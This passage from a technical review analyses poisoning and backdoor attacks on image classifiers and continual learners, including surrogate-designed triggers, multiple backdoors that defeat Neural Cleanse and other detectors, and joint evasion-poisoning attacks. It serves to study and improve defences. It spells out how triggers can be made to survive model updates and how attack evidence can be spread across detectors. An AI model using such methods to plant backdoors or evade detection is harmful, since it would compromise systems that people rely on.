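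Continuing to train on old attacks worked better. One method chose an attack for each batch of images, favouring the attacks that caused the most errors. Combined with the penalty, it kept accuracy at 58.5% against warping and 87.6% on unaltered images after the final update. But the model classified only 34.9% of images correctly when the test used the most damaging of the four attacks on each image.

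The penalty also roughly doubled the initial training time, from 8.7 hours to 17.2, and reduced clean accuracy by almost two points at that stage. With the method that revisited old attacks, each later update took about three hours, bringing the total to 26.9 hours. Training a new model on the worst of all four attacks took 61 hours and gave slightly better worst-case accuracy, 37.4%, but lower clean accuracy. On the two other datasets, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

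The model's task never changed in these experiments. A continual learner would have to retain its old classes as well as its old defences, and both might need space in the replay buffer. The defender also knew how to generate each new attack. In practice, a defender may have to catch an attack before learning to generate it. If the defender trained only on the newest attack, criminals could return to an older one, much as they can bring back malware that a classifier has forgotten.

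## Using black-box access to prepare poison or a backdoor

An attacker who builds a surrogate to evade a classifier can also use it to prepare training data for the classifier's next version. *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-box Poison Attacks?* (Perla, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) uses surrogates to poison the images that a continual learner stores for replay. *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) uses one to design a backdoor trigger. Both attacks are black-box because the attacker cannot see inside the target. As described, neither requires querying the target, so they combine poisoning with a surrogate but not with probing.

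### Poisoning the images kept for replay

Learners that used replay resisted Pawlak and colleagues' blurred images well because the attacker could reach only one task, so the older images in the buffer stayed clean. Perla and colleagues attack the buffer itself.

They describe a target that "provides only hard-label predictions without interactive access". A hard label is the predicted class alone, without a confidence score. "Without interactive access" probably means that the attacker cannot query the target. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, which studies attacks between models trained on different classes, describes a "non-interactive blackbox" setting with this restriction. The experiments fit this reading, since the surrogates learn from public images and not from the target's predictions.

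The attacker still has to know roughly what each of the target's tasks is about, because the surrogates train on relevant classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The altered images also have to reach the buffer. Someone who can write to it directly already has deep access to the defender's systems, while an outside supplier depends on the learner's rule for choosing which images to keep. The black-box version of *PACOL* required better data, because the attacker trained the surrogate on examples from the targeted task.

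Perla and colleagues tested the attacks on six learners that store examples: iCaRL, DER, FOSTER, MEMO, WA and a simple replay method. Each learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes. The surrogates were four common image networks. The attacker altered images with five methods, three that extend the fast gradient sign method and two that disrupt the surrogate's internal features. For comparison, Perla and colleagues repeated the tests with surrogates trained on CIFAR-100 itself.

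The table averages their results over the 20 combinations of surrogate and attack. Forgetting is in percentage points.

| Learner | Forgetting, surrogate trained on ImageNet | Forgetting, surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 | Altered images misclassified, surrogate trained on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 9.0 | 7.8 | 54 |
| DER | 7.7 | 7.9 | 48 |
| MEMO | 7.0 | 5.7 | 48 |
| iCaRL | 2.7 | 2.4 | 53 |
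| FOSTER | 0.8 | 0.4 | 51 |
| WA | −3.0 | −3.5 | 23 |

The choice of learner mattered far more than the choice of surrogate. Perla and colleagues describe simple replay, DER and MEMO as highly vulnerable, with accuracy falling from the early tasks onward. The other three learners resisted the attack at first but lost accuracy on later tasks.

They also conclude that surrogates trained on separate data are more effective than those trained on the target's own dataset, partly because fewer of their forgetting values were negative. But the counts were nearly the same, with 28 negative values out of 120 for separate data and 29 for shared data. Average forgetting across all the learners was about 4.0 points with separate data and 3.5 with shared data. It is safer to conclude that the attacker lost little or nothing by not having the target's images, which is still a problem for a defender who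 relies on keeping training data private.

The forgetting figures do not measure the harm from poison very well. They give the average drop from each task's initial accuracy to its final accuracy, and continual learners forget even when they are not attacked. Like backward transfer, the figures may also look better when an attack damages plasticity. Comparing the final accuracy of clean and poisoned learners, which Perla and colleagues also do, isolates the poison's effect better.

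The last column, which Perla and colleagues call transferability, has a similar problem because it counts every altered image that the target gets wrong. A learner that misclassifies 45% of ordinary images would score about 45% on this measure even if nobody had altered them. WA's rate stayed between 22% and 25% for every combination of surrogate and attack, so much of it may be ordinary mistakes. Subtracting the error rate on the same images before alteration would show how many mistakes the attack caused.

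### Designing a trigger without seeing the learner

Nguyen and colleagues attack prompt-based continual learners that have no replay buffer. These learners keep a large pretrained image model frozen and learn a pool of prompts, small sets of numbers that the system adds to the model's input to steer its predictions. Each prompt pᵢ has a key kᵢ. For a new image x, the frozen model computes a summary q(x), and the learner selects the prompts whose keys are most similar to it. Training on a new task adjusts the prompts, the keys and the final classifier.

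The attacker supplies the images for one class, such as one species of bird. Other suppliers provide the remaining classes, and the attacker sees neither their data nor the learner. The attacker adds a faint pattern to at most 25 of these images and leaves their labels correct. Later, adding a stronger version of the pattern to an image of any other class should make the learner assign that image to the attacker's class.

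Nguyen and colleagues set three requirements for such a trigger. It has to work on images from other suppliers (transferability), keep working as the model learns new tasks (resiliency), and depend on the backdoor rather than fool any model, backdoored or not (authenticity).

To meet the first requirement, the attacker trains a surrogate learner on a public dataset together with the images of the attacker's own class. This extends *Narcissus* (2022), an earlier clean-label attack that also replaced the unavailable victim model with a surrogate. The attacker then looks for the pattern δ that minimizes

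Σ L(f(x + δ; P), m), with no pixel changed by more than 16/255

The sum runs over images x of the attacker's class m, f is the surrogate, P is its pool of prompts, and L is the error measured against label m. The pattern makes the surrogate classify these images even more strongly as m. Nguyen and colleagues expect triggered images from other classes to select the same prompts, which would lead the model to label them m.

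To meet the second requirement, the attacker simulates later updates. The attacker first trains the surrogate on data set aside for this stage, then alternates between 20 rounds of adjusting the trigger and one more pass of training the surrogate, repeating this cycle five or ten times. A trigger that works on only one version of the prompts should do badly in this process.

The third requirement affects how the attacker measures error. The usual method, softmax with cross-entropy, compares the target class's score with every other class's score. Suppose the target class scores 5 and another class scores 8. Softmax gives the target a probability of only about 0.05, so the error is still large, and reducing it pushes the target's score much higher. The resulting pattern may become so strong that even an unpoisoned model assigns inputs containing it to the target class.

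Nguyen and colleagues instead use binary cross-entropy, which judges each class separately. A score of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.993, whatever the other classes score, so there is almost no pressure to raise it further. The trigger can remain too weak to fool a clean model because the poisoned images will train the victim model to respond to it. They acknowledge that some competition between classes may still be useful, and their algorithm uses ordinary cross-entropy for the first version of the trigger.

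### How well the backdoor worked

The main tests used ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of 200 kinds of object. Nguyen and colleagues divided the classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and put the attacker's class in the first. The attacker designed the trigger using Tiny ImageNet. Attack success, in percent, was as follows:

| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
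| L2P | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| L2P-PGP | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| DualPrompt | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than about one point. CODA-Prompt resisted the attack best over 20 tasks, probably because it blends all its prompts instead of selecting a few. Prompts learned from clean data therefore still influence the result even when an image carries the trigger.

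The trigger also transferred between very different images. On CUB200, a set of bird photographs, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time whether the attacker used Tiny ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the way prompts work. In one learner, triggered images were consistently closest to the prompt that ordinary images matched least.

Another explanation is that the surrogate resembled most of the victims. It used L2P's settings, and L2P was among the learners most vulnerable to the attack. Five of the six victims also used the same kind of pretrained model as the surrogate. That model is frozen and computes the summaries used to select prompts, so the attacker already had a copy of an important part of the target. The attack was somewhat less successful against HiDe-Prompt, which used a model with different pretraining. An attacker may therefore learn a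 good deal about a system built on a popular public model without sending it any queries.

The evidence that simulating updates helps comes mainly from comparisons with *Narcissus*. Both attacks began with high success rates on CUB200, but the success rate of *Narcissus* fell as the learner added tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, its success rate averaged about 14% against L2P and 43% against DualPrompt by the end. However, the new attack differs from *Narcissus* in how it measures error as well as in simulating updates. Increasing the number of update cycles from 5 to 10 or 20 did not consistently help. Testing a version with binary cross-entropy but no simulated updates would show whether the simulated updates are needed.

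The attack's success rate against the two L2P learners stayed above 99% when the attacker's class arrived in the fourth or tenth task instead of the first. The tenth task was the last, so no later updates could have weakened the backdoor, but that test does show that the trigger works on classes the model learned earlier.

### How much poison it takes

*Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the paper, also varies the number of poisoned images. With ten ImageNet-R tasks, the attack's success rate against L2P was 0% with no poisoned images, 92% with five and almost 100% with 25.

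Nguyen and colleagues accurately describe 25 images as 0.1% of the training data, but the attacker supplies only one of the 200 classes. ImageNet-R has about 120 training images per class on average, so 25 is about a fifth of the attacker's contribution. CUB200 has only about 30 per class, so the attacker alters most of them. Someone who supplies a whole class can alter that many. Someone who contributes a few images to a class that others also supply would have less control, although the result with five images suggests that a few might be enough.

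A defender who checks each supplier separately might notice such a large group of altered images. Lin and colleagues' filter looks for such groups, but they did not test it on this attack. In two of the three attacks they tested, BadNets and the Latent Task Backdoor, the poisoned images had false labels. This attack uses correct labels, so a defender would have to detect the pattern itself.

Two standard tests for backdoors, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, did not detect the attack. Fine-tuning the model on 1,200 clean images left attack success at 97% or more. A stronger method, Feature Shift Tuning, resets the final classifier's weights before fine-tuning. It reduced attack success to zero but lowered clean accuracy from about 62% to between 54% and 57%. It also needs stored images from every task, which these learners are designed not to keep.

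Nguyen and colleagues suggest watching which prompts the learner selects, since it repeatedly selects the same ones for triggered images. They did not test this defence, and an attacker who knew about it could try to spread the trigger's effect over several prompts.

### Checking that the backdoor is responsible

A high attack success rate does not prove that a model contains a backdoor, because an optimized trigger may work as ordinary evasion, which needs no poisoned training data. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by running triggers on learners that had never trained on poisoned images.

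Triggers designed with softmax and cross-entropy as the error measure fooled a clean L2P learner 74% of the time after ten tasks, and clean DualPrompt learners 34%, 43% and 97% of the time with 5, 10 and 20 tasks. Triggers designed with binary cross-entropy fooled the same learners 0% of the time in every test. In the 20-task test, an attacker using the older softmax triggers could therefore have reported 97% success without planting a backdoor.

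In a hypothetical example, two attackers each report that their trigger succeeds 95% of the time against a poisoned model. As a control, a researcher trains a second model on the same tasks in the same order, but without the poison.

| Images given the attacker's label (%) | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model, ordinary images | 1 | 1 |
| Unpoisoned model, triggered images | 80 | 2 |
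| Poisoned model, triggered images | 95 | 95 |
| Increase from the trigger alone | 79 | 1 |
| Further increase after poisoning | 15 | 93 |

Almost all of Trigger B's success depends on the poison. Trigger A mostly works as evasion, and poisoning adds only 15 points.

However, those 15 points may understate the backdoor's effect. Trigger A already fools the clean model on 80 of the 100 images, so poisoning could add errors on only the other 20. If the poisoned model still misclassifies the original 80, poisoning has added errors on 15 of those 20. Repeating the test with a fainter trigger would leave more room to measure the backdoor's effect. Nguyen and colleagues made their trigger pattern three times stronger at test time than in the poisoned images, so a fair control has to use the same test-time strength on both the clean and poisoned models.

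Researchers need to repeat the clean-model control after every update to a continual learner. An evasive pattern can keep working through several updates, and the DualPrompt results suggest that its success may rise as the number of tasks grows. A backdoor could therefore fade while the trigger's total success rate stayed high, and a researcher who tested only the poisoned model would wrongly conclude that the backdoor had lasted. The control matters most for triggers that the attacker has optimized, since a small white square in the corner of an image is less likely to make a clean model misclassify the image.

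Removing the poisoned files and retraining should eliminate most of Trigger B's effect but would leave Trigger A highly effective, so the defender would also have to make the model more resistant to evasion. In the malware example, the same pattern serves for both evasion and poisoning, so its success against the April model could come from either or both.

### What the surrogate adds and what remains untested

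Training a surrogate takes effort. Nguyen and colleagues spent about 12 hours preparing a trigger on ImageNet-R. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label backdoor whose trigger comes from a formula and needs no surrogate, training data or optimization. The attack success rate reached up to 95.7% with only 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and more than 83% with 520 on ImageNet-100.

*Checkerboard* does not simulate later updates, so its trigger might fade sooner in a continual learner. But the result means that a successful attack using a surrogate does not prove the surrogate was necessary. To measure the surrogate's contribution, researchers would have to compare the two kinds of trigger on the same learner, with the same number of poisoned images.

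Nguyen and colleagues separate some of the attack's effects. The trigger alone succeeds 0% of the time, and the poison alone barely changes clean accuracy. They do not measure how much harm the surrogate could do alone, for example if used only for evasion. Perla and colleagues measure how often altered images fool the target, but that figure does not give the harm from evasion alone without the error rate on unaltered images. A comparison with randomly altered images in the buffer would also help show how much of the poisoning damage depends on the surrogate.

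Probing might make either attack stronger. An attacker who could query a prompt-based learner might work out which pretrained model it uses and choose a better surrogate. The attacker could also use queries to check whether a backdoor had faded and more poison was needed. In both studies, however, the attacker prepares the poison without feedback from the target.

Neither study combines all three threats, and their results can't just be put together, because Perla and colleagues' attack needs stored examples and the learners that Nguyen and colleagues attack keep none. Testing both attacks on one system would require a learner with a replay buffer and a new version of the backdoor designed for it. The trigger could stop working if the poisoned buffer made that learner forget the attacker's target class, but replaying images that carry the trigger could instead preserve the backdoor.

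## Several backdoors in one training set

More than one attacker may poison the same public dataset. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct test of several backdoors in one training set. A single model learned all of them with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and most existing defences failed to stop the majority of them. The models were trained once on a fixed dataset, so the experiments do not show what would happen in a continual learner. The experiments also covered only backdoors, without any probing of the model or poison meant to lower its accuracy.

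### Seven backdoors, alone and together

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, some much rarer than others. The seven triggers were a small checkerboard patch in a corner, a single pixel in a corner, faint random noise, a faint dimple pattern, faint stripes, a change to the image's frequencies, and the optimized trigger from *Narcissus*. The stripe and Narcissus attacks left labels correct. The GTSRB tests omitted Narcissus because its trigger is hard to optimize for images of varying size. No image carried more than one trigger, and no attack was adapted to the others, so the mixture resembles the work of several attackers who do not coordinate.

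The 2024 paper describes the attacks as having different target classes. The version published in 2025 reports the same results for undefended models but describes the targets as random, with repeats allowed. Seven targets drawn at random from ten classes would all be different only about 6% of the time, so some of the CIFAR-10 attacks may have shared a target.

These were the attack success rates without any defence, in percent:

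| Trigger | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.9 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| Single pixel | 67.1 | 35.0 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Random noise | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Dimple pattern | 99.9 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stripes | 18.9 | 45.4 | 57.0 | 49.4 |
| Narcissus | 75.6 | 99.9 | – | – |
| Frequency | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
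| Average | 79.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 89.2 |

On both datasets, clean accuracy with all the attacks present was within 0.6 points of its average with one attack. Some backdoors succeeded much more often in the mixture than alone and others much less often, which the average success rates don't show. On GTSRB, the average rose only because of the single-pixel backdoor, which failed alone but succeeded 93% of the time in the mixture. Without it, the average would have fallen slightly, from 89.1% to 88.5%.

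Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch, which sits in the same corner as the single pixel, trained the network to respond to that corner, but they did not test this by removing the patch from the mixture. The shared corner cannot be the full explanation, because the same two triggers were also combined on CIFAR-10, where the single pixel became less effective. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the single-pixel attack did much better in the mixture even after five of the tested defences retrained the GTSRB model on filtered data. It then succeeded at most 2.4% of the time alone and at least 91% of the time in the mixture.

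A researcher who tested the single-pixel attack only by itself would have dismissed it as harmless on traffic signs.

### Why defences built for one backdoor fail

Neural Cleanse, one of the defences tested, looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. A backdoor's target should need a much smaller pattern than the rest. The method measures how unusual each class is with

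anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. It flags a class if the index is above 2 and the pattern is unusually small.

In an invented example with ten classes, the one attacked class needs a pattern of size 15, and the others need sizes from 70 to 110 in steps of 5. The median is 87.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the attacked class has an index of 3.9 and is easy to spot. If six classes are attacked instead and need sizes of 12, 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25, while the four clean classes need 80, 90, 100 and 110, the median falls to 23.5 and even the smallest pattern has an index of only 0.8. The clean classes are now the outliers, but the method ignores unusually large patterns. The search still finds small patterns for the attacked classes, but the comparison between classes no longer flags them.

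This probably explains the failure on CIFAR-10, where up to seven of the ten classes were targets. It is less convincing for GTSRB, where at most six of 43 classes were targets. The median class there was still clean, yet Neural Cleanse detected no backdoors. The extra small patterns also increase the MAD, though probably not by much.

The table gives average attack success, in percent, after each defence:

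| Defence | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 89.2 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6 | 81.1 | 9.7 | 89.2 |
| Activation Clustering | 66.3 | 83.2 | 59.5 | 88.8 |
| Spectral Signatures | 21.7 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 80.8 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81.3 | 63.9 | 45.5 | 86.2 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 50.5 | 67.2 | 69.7 | 81.7 |
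| BaDLoss | 4.0 | 8.0 | 32.7 | 10.3 |

A mixture of backdoors can also break the assumptions behind other defences. Activation Clustering splits each class's images into two groups by the network's internal activations and removes the smaller group, but a class that two attackers target may form three groups. Anti-Backdoor Learning removes a fixed quota of the images that the model learns fastest, so one backdoor that is very easy to learn can fill the quota and leave the others in place.

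Several of these defences were already weak against a single attack, however, so the mixture does not explain all of their failures. Anti-Backdoor Learning did better against the mixture on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse on GTSRB gives the clearest evidence of a new failure. It reduced the success rates of four attacks to below 1% when each was used alone, but all four succeeded at least 93% of the time in the mixture.

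*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) reports a similar problem with SODA, a detector that also looks for unusual classes, when all ten CIFAR-10 classes were attacked at once. But the paper's own detector separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly in that test. Additional backdoors can therefore make a poisoned model easier to detect if the detector does not depend on most classes being clean.

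### Comparing loss histories

Alex and colleagues designed BaDLoss to make fewer assumptions about the attack. A model's loss on an image is its error on that image, which usually falls during training. Some poisoned images are easier to learn than ordinary ones because the trigger is simple, while others are harder because the label contradicts the rest of the picture. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus images had a higher loss than clean images for about ten passes through the data and a lower loss after that. BaDLoss looks for images whose loss changes in an unusual way, whether they are learned quickly or slowly.

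The defender needs 250 images known to be clean and includes them in the training set. The defender then trains a model for 30 passes and records each image's loss after every pass. If sᵢ is the list of losses for image i, its suspicion score is

scoreᵢ = average of ln ‖sᵢ − g‖ over the 50 nearest clean histories g

The defender discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

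For example, suppose a known clean image has losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 over three passes. Another ordinary image, with losses of 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6, is 0.17 away. A poisoned image that the model learns quickly, with losses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, is 1.58 away. A second poisoned image that it learns slowly, with losses of 2.3, 2.0 and 1.2, is 1.26 away. A defence that removed only the fastest-learned images would miss the second poisoned image.

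BaDLoss reduced average attack success in the mixture to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on GTSRB. The 2024 paper reports averages of 64.48% and 84.28% for other defences, but these include the undefended model. Without it, the six defences averaged 61.7% and 83.5%. The eight defences compared in the 2025 version averaged 63.4% and 74.8%. One of them, Causal Backdoor Defence, did slightly better than BaDLoss on GTSRB, but its clean accuracy was only 72%.

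The CIFAR-10 result also varies between tests. In a separate test of the rejection threshold, the same setting gave an average attack success rate of 11.35%, mainly because the random-noise attack succeeded 30% of the time instead of 6%. The stripes worked 34% of the time in both tests, and rejecting 70% of the data only reduced this to 19%. The researchers doubled the strength of the stripes at test time, so some of that success may be ordinary evasion. Testing the same stripes on a model trained on clean data would show whether it is.

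### The price of rejecting 40%

Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, so at least four-fifths of the discarded images were clean. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 94.8% on GTSRB. On GTSRB, BaDLoss rejected 52.5% of the clean images in the rarest classes, compared with 25.5% in the most common classes.

The high threshold also complicates the comparison with other defences. Spectral Signatures, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation each removed 15% of the data. When BaDLoss removed 20% on CIFAR-10, attacks still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 46% for Spectral Signatures. On GTSRB, BaDLoss kept its advantage, with attacks succeeding 48% of the time after it removed only 10%. The researchers did not test how well the other methods would do if they also removed 40%.

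An attacker who knew about BaDLoss could try to design a trigger that gives poisoned images the same loss history as clean ones. Alex and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation because the attacker would have to train many models, but they did not test it.

### More attacks or more poison?

Each attack kept its full poisoning rate in the mixture, so the mixture poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images, while most of the attacks poisoned only 1% when tested alone. On GTSRB, the total was about 10%. A defence could therefore fail against the mixture because the attacks are varied or because much more of the data is poisoned.

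If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 clean ones, about 9% of the class is poisoned. If a second attack adds another 500 to the same class, the share rises to about 17%. A defence that removes 15% of each class could not then remove all the poison, even if it ranked every image perfectly. A single attacker who supplied 1,000 images with the same trigger would cause the same problem.

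Separating the two explanations requires at least four conditions, shown here for seven attacks:

| Condition | Number of attacks | Poison per attack | Total poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| B | 7 | 1% | 7% |
| C | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| D | 7 | 0.14% | 1% |

Alex and colleagues essentially compared A with B. Comparing B with C, or A with D, would vary the number of attacks while holding the total constant. Conditions A and C would each need seven runs, one for each attack.

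Li, He and colleagues (2024) made a comparison like that between B and C in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with either one trigger or ten triggers that split that 10% equally and targeted the same class. Attack success averaged 97.96% for the single triggers and 97.95% for the ten together. Splitting the poison therefore barely reduced attack success, although a difference would be hard to detect with rates this close to 100%.

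Success fell when less of the data was poisoned in total. When ten triggers shared a target, the average success rate across four kinds of network was 83% with 1% of the data poisoned and 33% with 0.2%, or about ten images per trigger. Li and colleagues did not report results for single triggers at these lower totals, so the fall may be due to too little poison per trigger rather than competition between triggers. But a small total can be enough on some datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images, Alex and colleagues poisoned 0.28% of the data with five attacks, which succeeded 89% of the time on average.

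These results cover only whether the model learns the backdoors. The most useful evidence on defences comes from changing the targets while keeping ten triggers and 10% poison. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which disables neurons that appear to carry a backdoor, reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 10% when all the triggers led to one class. When the targets were random, the rate fell only from 88% to 79%. The amount of poison cannot explain that difference, so the spread of targets itself affects how well pruning works.

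More recent defences do not necessarily address the harder case. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) and *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) consider attackers who use several triggers that all lead to the same class. The first also assumes that the classifier is frozen after training.

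### Backdoors planted one after another

Attackers can target a continual learner at different times. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) argued that anyone who installs several backdoors by poisoning must install them together, because training on a new one would make the model forget the old ones. Later experiments partly support this claim.

*Coward* (2025) planted two backdoors in succession in a CIFAR-10 model. When they had different targets, the second weakened the first much more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Backdoors with the same target tended to coexist. The paper attributes this to the model treating unfamiliar patterns in general as a sign of the attacker's class, so a second backdoor either reinforces that association or replaces it. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) found similar conflicts between independent attackers in federated learning, where many participants repeatedly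 update a shared model.

Li and colleagues added ten triggers to a model in sequence, with ten passes of training for each. A single-pixel trigger succeeded 92% of the time at first, 41% after the second backdoor and 2% after the third. But a later trigger could revive an earlier one. A checkerboard trigger's success rate had fallen to 45% but returned to 100% when the model learned a different trigger with similar pixels. An attacker might therefore accidentally restore another attacker's backdoor.

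According to the paper's formula, the earlier poisoned images stayed in the training data throughout. If so, it is surprising that the first backdoor disappeared so completely, because the same triggers coexisted when the model learned them all at once. It would mean that the order of training matters even when the final dataset is the same. If the earlier poisoned images were absent, ordinary forgetting could explain more of the disappearance.

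The clean images were the same at every stage, so even this experiment had no new tasks to learn.

### What a continual test would need

A first experiment could compare placing a fixed set of poisoned images in one task with spreading the same images across several. This would show whether backdoors that coexist in a single training run also coexist when they arrive in different tasks. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with shared and different targets, and measure every backdoor after every update. They could record the results in a matrix like the one for clean accuracy, with one column for each backdoor, because a final average could hide that one backdoor had vanished and another had revived.

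Which backdoors survive would also depend on the type of learner. A replay buffer of 2,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images would contain about 20 from each attack that poisoned 1% of the data. Those images might keep all the backdoors active, including ones that would otherwise overwrite each other. A learner without a buffer might lose the older backdoors, unless it protects the parameters they depend on.

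BaDLoss would need changes before it could defend a continual learner. It retrains the model from scratch, which is impossible if the earlier data is gone. It would also need known clean examples that represent each new task. In Hu and Duan's sequences of 500-image tasks, 250 such examples would be half of each task. Alex and colleagues found BaDLoss less reliable on Imagenette, a dataset of about 9,500 images, probably because loss histories vary more when there is less data.

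For a malware vendor, the first few examples of a new family would probably be the files most likely to be discarded by mistake. The defence might also miss poison that reinforces an existing backdoor. A model that learned a trigger in January would start February's training with a low loss on similar poisoned files, just as it would on familiar clean files. Researchers would therefore have to test BaDLoss on models that already contain a backdoor, not only on models trained from scratch.

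## When altered inputs and poisoned models reinforce each other

Backdoors planted in the same model can revive or overwrite one another. Poisoning can also interact with evasion, because an attacker who has slightly corrupted the model may need to alter the input less to get the wrong answer. Research on this pair covers two effects that are easy to confuse. The attacks can reinforce each other, doing more harm together than their separate effects would suggest, or the defences can conflict, so that protecting against one attack makes the other easier. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. None of the experiments below follows a model through successive tasks.

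### A joint attack on the input and the model

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, combined the two attacks in a single optimization. Their attacker supplies a pretrained network that a developer builds into a product, and later alters some of the inputs the product receives. The attacker can see the whole model and chooses both the images to attack and the wrong class for each. The attacker solves

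min over θ in F_δ(θ₀) of the average over x₀ in T of [ min over x in F_ε(x₀) of ℓ(x, t; θ) ]

θ₀ is the clean model's parameters and θ is the poisoned model's. T is the set of images to attack, x is the altered version of image x₀, and ℓ is the model's error measured against the wrong class t. The set F_ε(x₀) contains images that differ from x₀ by at most ε. The set F_δ(θ₀) contains models that behave almost like the clean model on other inputs, within a limit δ. Setting δ to zero gives pure evasion, and setting ε to zero gives pure poisoning. If the attacker adds the same change to every image and wants the same wrong class each time, the formula describes a backdoor.

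Pang and colleagues measure an attack's efficacy, fidelity loss and specificity loss. Efficacy is the poisoned model's confidence that the altered image belongs to class t. Fidelity loss is the size of the change to the image. Specificity loss is the share of other inputs on which the poisoned and clean models disagree. An attacker wants high efficacy and low losses, but has to accept some loss of fidelity or specificity to cause any error.

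The attack alternates between adjusting the image to fool the current model and retraining the model on the original data mixed with copies of the adjusted image. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, and the process usually converges in fewer than 20 rounds.

### Why a small change to one saves a large change to the other

Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near an image, and the image lies at distance h from it. An evasion attack moves the image all the way to the boundary, while a poisoning attack pushes the boundary out to the image in a bulge of height h. Every other input inside the bulge also changes class, which is the specificity loss. If the attacker first moves the image a fraction z of the way to the original boundary, the bulge only needs a height of (1 − z)h.

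Pang and colleagues model the bulge as a slice off a sphere in d dimensions. When the bulge is shallow, its volume is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2. Moving the image a tenth of the way therefore reduces the volume to 0.9^1.5, or 85%, of its original value in two dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the example they use, the same move reduces it to 0.9^25.5, or about 7%, eliminating about 93% of the collateral errors.

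They prove that in this model the proportional saving always exceeds the proportional cost. The model explains the direction of the effect better than its size, because the formula would predict an almost total saving for real images, which have thousands of dimensions.

### How much reinforcement the experiments found

Pang and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, 20 classes of ImageNet, the GTSRB traffic signs, and ISIC, a set of skin photographs sorted into seven diagnoses. They used ResNet-101 for the skin photographs and the smaller ResNet-18 for the other datasets. They attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset and expressed each loss as a fraction of the loss a pure attack would need.

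On traffic signs, with efficacy fixed at 90% confidence, specificity loss fell by more than 48% when the attack changed the image 5% as much as pure evasion required. On CIFAR-10, accepting a tenth of pure poisoning's specificity loss reduced the image change needed by 37%.

These fractions can make a small improvement look large. Pure poisoning of the traffic-sign model reduced accuracy on other images by only 0.27 percentage points, so removing half of that loss preserves about 0.13 points. The attacker had more to gain on ImageNet, where pure poisoning reduced accuracy by 3.8 points.

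The joint attack also produced higher confidence than either attack alone. On the skin photographs, with each loss limited to 0.2, confidence in the wrong diagnosis was about 0.25 with evasion, about 0.4 with poisoning, and more than 0.8 with both, which exceeds the sum of the separate results (0.65).

Whether this counts as an interaction depends on whether the effects are measured in probability or log-odds. Confidence is an S-shaped function of the model's score, so equal increases in the score do not produce equal increases in confidence. Suppose the clean model gives the wrong diagnosis a probability of 5%. If one attack alone raises this to 25%, it adds 1.85 to the log-odds, and if the other alone raises it to 40%, it adds 2.54. Adding both increases to the original log-odds of −2.94 gives 1.44, or a probability of 81%. Two attacks whose effects add up on the log-odds scale could therefore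 produce nearly the reported result. The smaller losses of fidelity and specificity are better evidence of reinforcement, because Pang and colleagues measured them at a fixed confidence.

The joint attack is also compared with each attack alone. Running ordinary evasion against a separately poisoned model would show how much of the gain requires one attacker to plan both attacks, and how much two attackers could produce without coordinating.

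### Spreading an attack across two defences

An attacker who alters both the input and the model can divide the evidence between them. On ImageNet, as fidelity loss rose from 0 to 0.35, the share of attacks caught by a detector of unusual inputs rose from 17% to 53%, while the share caught by a detector of distortions in the model fell from 63% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker chose an intermediate fidelity loss, two input detectors caught 29% and 43% of the attacks, and the model detector caught 29%.

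Pang and colleagues also retrained the poisoned models on evasive images, which is the closest the study comes to a model update. After this retraining, ordinary evasion succeeded less than 40% of the time on the skin photographs. Inputs prepared together with the poisoned model still succeeded almost 80% of the time, even though the maximum change allowed to them was a thirtieth as large.

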